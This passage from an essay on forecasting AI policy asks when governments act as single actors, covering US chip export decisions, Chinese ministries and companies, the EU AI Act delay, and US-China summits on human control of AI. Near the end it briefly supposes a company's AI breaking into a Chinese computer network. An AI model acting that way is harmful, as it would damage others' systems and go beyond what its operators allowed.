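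Several things could have ended the delay. News reports had linked Nvidia's chief executive to a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, an accusation China calls groundless. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, had proposed a bill that would force a decision within 30 days. Another senator, Michael Bennet, had asked the administration to consider blacklisting Megaspeed and to reply by 24 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. The blacklisting came a day before that deadline. Any of these pressures might have been enough, so we can't tell which mattered.

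A simpler explanation treats the government as a single actor. Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in May, September and November. Each approval came in the same month as a meeting or the month before, and the blacklisting came four days after the last meeting. Perhaps Trump wanted to wait, and Lutnick did what the president preferred once they had spoken privately. When reporters asked Trump about the divisions in his administration, he said "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", as quoted in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Gulf News reports that he later backed Lutnick.

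But the Commerce Department announced a much broader restriction on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. The rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent computing power from local data centres. China's commerce ministry objected strongly and threatened countermeasures. A government trying not to offend Xi would have waited until after the meeting. Neither the president's diplomacy nor Lutnick's resistance fully explains the timing.

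The blacklisting may also have had little effect on Nvidia's sales, because Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list in June 2025, about 17 months before the government acted. A forecaster asking whether Nvidia would sell Megaspeed more chips could have done better by following Nvidia's own decisions.

### Two ideas of how to win

American officials who all want to win can still disagree about how. Some want to keep good chips from China. Others think the United States should sell China somewhat older ones, so that Chinese companies keep depending on American technology and have less reason to develop their own. According to Caputo and Curi, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick of the second view. Nvidia would profit from these sales. The administration has allowed sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, with a 25%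 tariff. Trump has also suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

"The US wants to win" was therefore consistent with either a ban or a sale, the kind of flexibility Allison complained about. To predict chip policy, a forecaster needs to know which officials hold which view and who will draft the next rule. After the November summit, Bessent played down the split, describing the administration's officials as "all committed to following President Trump's instructions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A cabinet member would probably say this in public whether or not officials still disagreed.

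The president's words can be a poor guide too. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that on 20 November he said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, but admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. The rule his Commerce Department had announced four days earlier exempts companies headquartered in the United States. After the Megaspeed delay, a forecaster should probably wait for a draft rule before expecting such a ban.

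### Ministries, provinces and companies in China

After the United States began to allow H200 sales, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", although someone who believed that "China" wanted American chips would have expected large ones. One reason, according to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, is that the Chinese government requires companies to get approval before they buy the chips. He thinks this slows China's AI laboratories. By 2026, the central government was itself limiting access to American chips, apparently to encourage companies to use Chinese ones, whereas the newsletter sentence that Sourbut criticised had described China as trying to preserve that access.

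Graylin, who worked in technology in the United States and China for 35 years, says Washington is wrong to think the state directs Chinese AI. He says the Chinese laboratories compete with each other much more than they coordinate against the United States. They release their models freely for different commercial reasons. Alibaba wants customers for its cloud services, DeepSeek wants to attract researchers, and MiniMax wants outside developers to build on its models. He also says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before they became famous in January 2025. If he is right, a forecaster who followed only Beijing's plans would have missed the most important Chinese release of that period.

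Graylin wants looser American export controls, and his case is stronger if Chinese companies act independently of the state. But he also reports that the Chinese state can direct companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake, and that it recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. His account suggests that the companies are the better unit for predicting what kinds of products will appear, and the central government for predicting which chips those products will run on.

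Chinese provinces and cities also compete for investment, and often support the same fashionable industries. In July 2025, the *People's Daily* reported that Xi had asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His question suggests that local officials were not all following a single national plan. A forecast of how many data centres China will build therefore has to allow for officials who want one locally, even if Beijing would prefer fewer.

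We can learn less from public statements about disagreements in Beijing. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of "fearmongering" and "malicious competition". Less than two weeks later, at the White House, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. The two statements don't necessarily conflict. Amodei had written in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, so Guo had reason to attack it even if his government shared some of Amodei's worries about safety.

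In November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, and two days later Xi spoke of managing differences constructively. They may have disagreed, or the government may have planned for the ministry to make threats while its leader sounded friendly. We know about the argument in the Oval Office because six people described it to reporters. Nobody has published a similar account from Beijing, so China's government may look more united than the American one only because outsiders hear less about what happens inside it.

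### A change of mind in Brussels

A government body can change its behaviour under the same leader. In July 2025, a European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause in applying the European Union's AI Act. In November, the same Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and the member governments had to approve the change, which came into force in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the change delayed those rules until December 2027 and August 2028, but added a ban on AI-generated intimate images.

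A forecaster who assumed that Europe regulates AI strictly would have predicted the original Act and the new ban, but not the delay. Studying only the Commission wouldn't have been enough either, because anyone who took its July statement as settled policy would have been wrong within five months.

### When a state acts as one party

Despite these divisions, the United States and China each acted as a single party when they made agreements with each other. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement still used "AI", according to The Express Tribune. Bessent had worked on the channel in meetings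 with Chinese officials before the summit. To predict the agreement, a forecaster needed to know what the two leaders and their negotiators wanted, but not the views of the FTC, California or Alibaba.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about human control of nuclear weapons. Two very different American presidents took similar positions on this subject, which supports using the country as the unit.

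The same goes for the pace of AI development. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The agreements announced at the two summits don't limit how fast companies can train models. A prediction that the two governments would talk about safety without agreeing to slow down would have been right, despite the disagreements in Washington.

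"Governments" was less useful for predicting what each leader would say about international rules. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A forecaster could treat each state as one actor in this case, but needed a separate forecast for each state.

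The single-actor assumption also works well when one office can carry out its own decision. A president can refuse to endorse a slowdown or sign a joint statement on his own. He can also appeal to a company's directors himself, as Trump did when he assured Nvidia's board that Huang's return would not threaten national security. But for a blacklisting, he needs a department to write a rule. A forecaster can often find out in advance who must carry out a leader's decision, and should be less confident if any of them opposes it.

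In an emergency, a government may be able to overrule most of the people who could delay it. In February 1942, American car makers stopped producing civilian cars on the government's orders and switched to making weapons. An observer could have predicted that Ford and General Motors would comply without studying their managers. Something similar could happen with AI if a government treated it as a wartime project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The administration's restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026 were much narrower, but they also show that officials can override a company's plans.

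An agreement between two leaders still depends on other people to carry it out. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the September announcement didn't specify when the incident channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's AI broke into a Chinese computer network, the company might well know before the White House did. A prompt warning to Beijing would then depend on how quickly the company's staff told officials and whether those officials agreed to pass it on.
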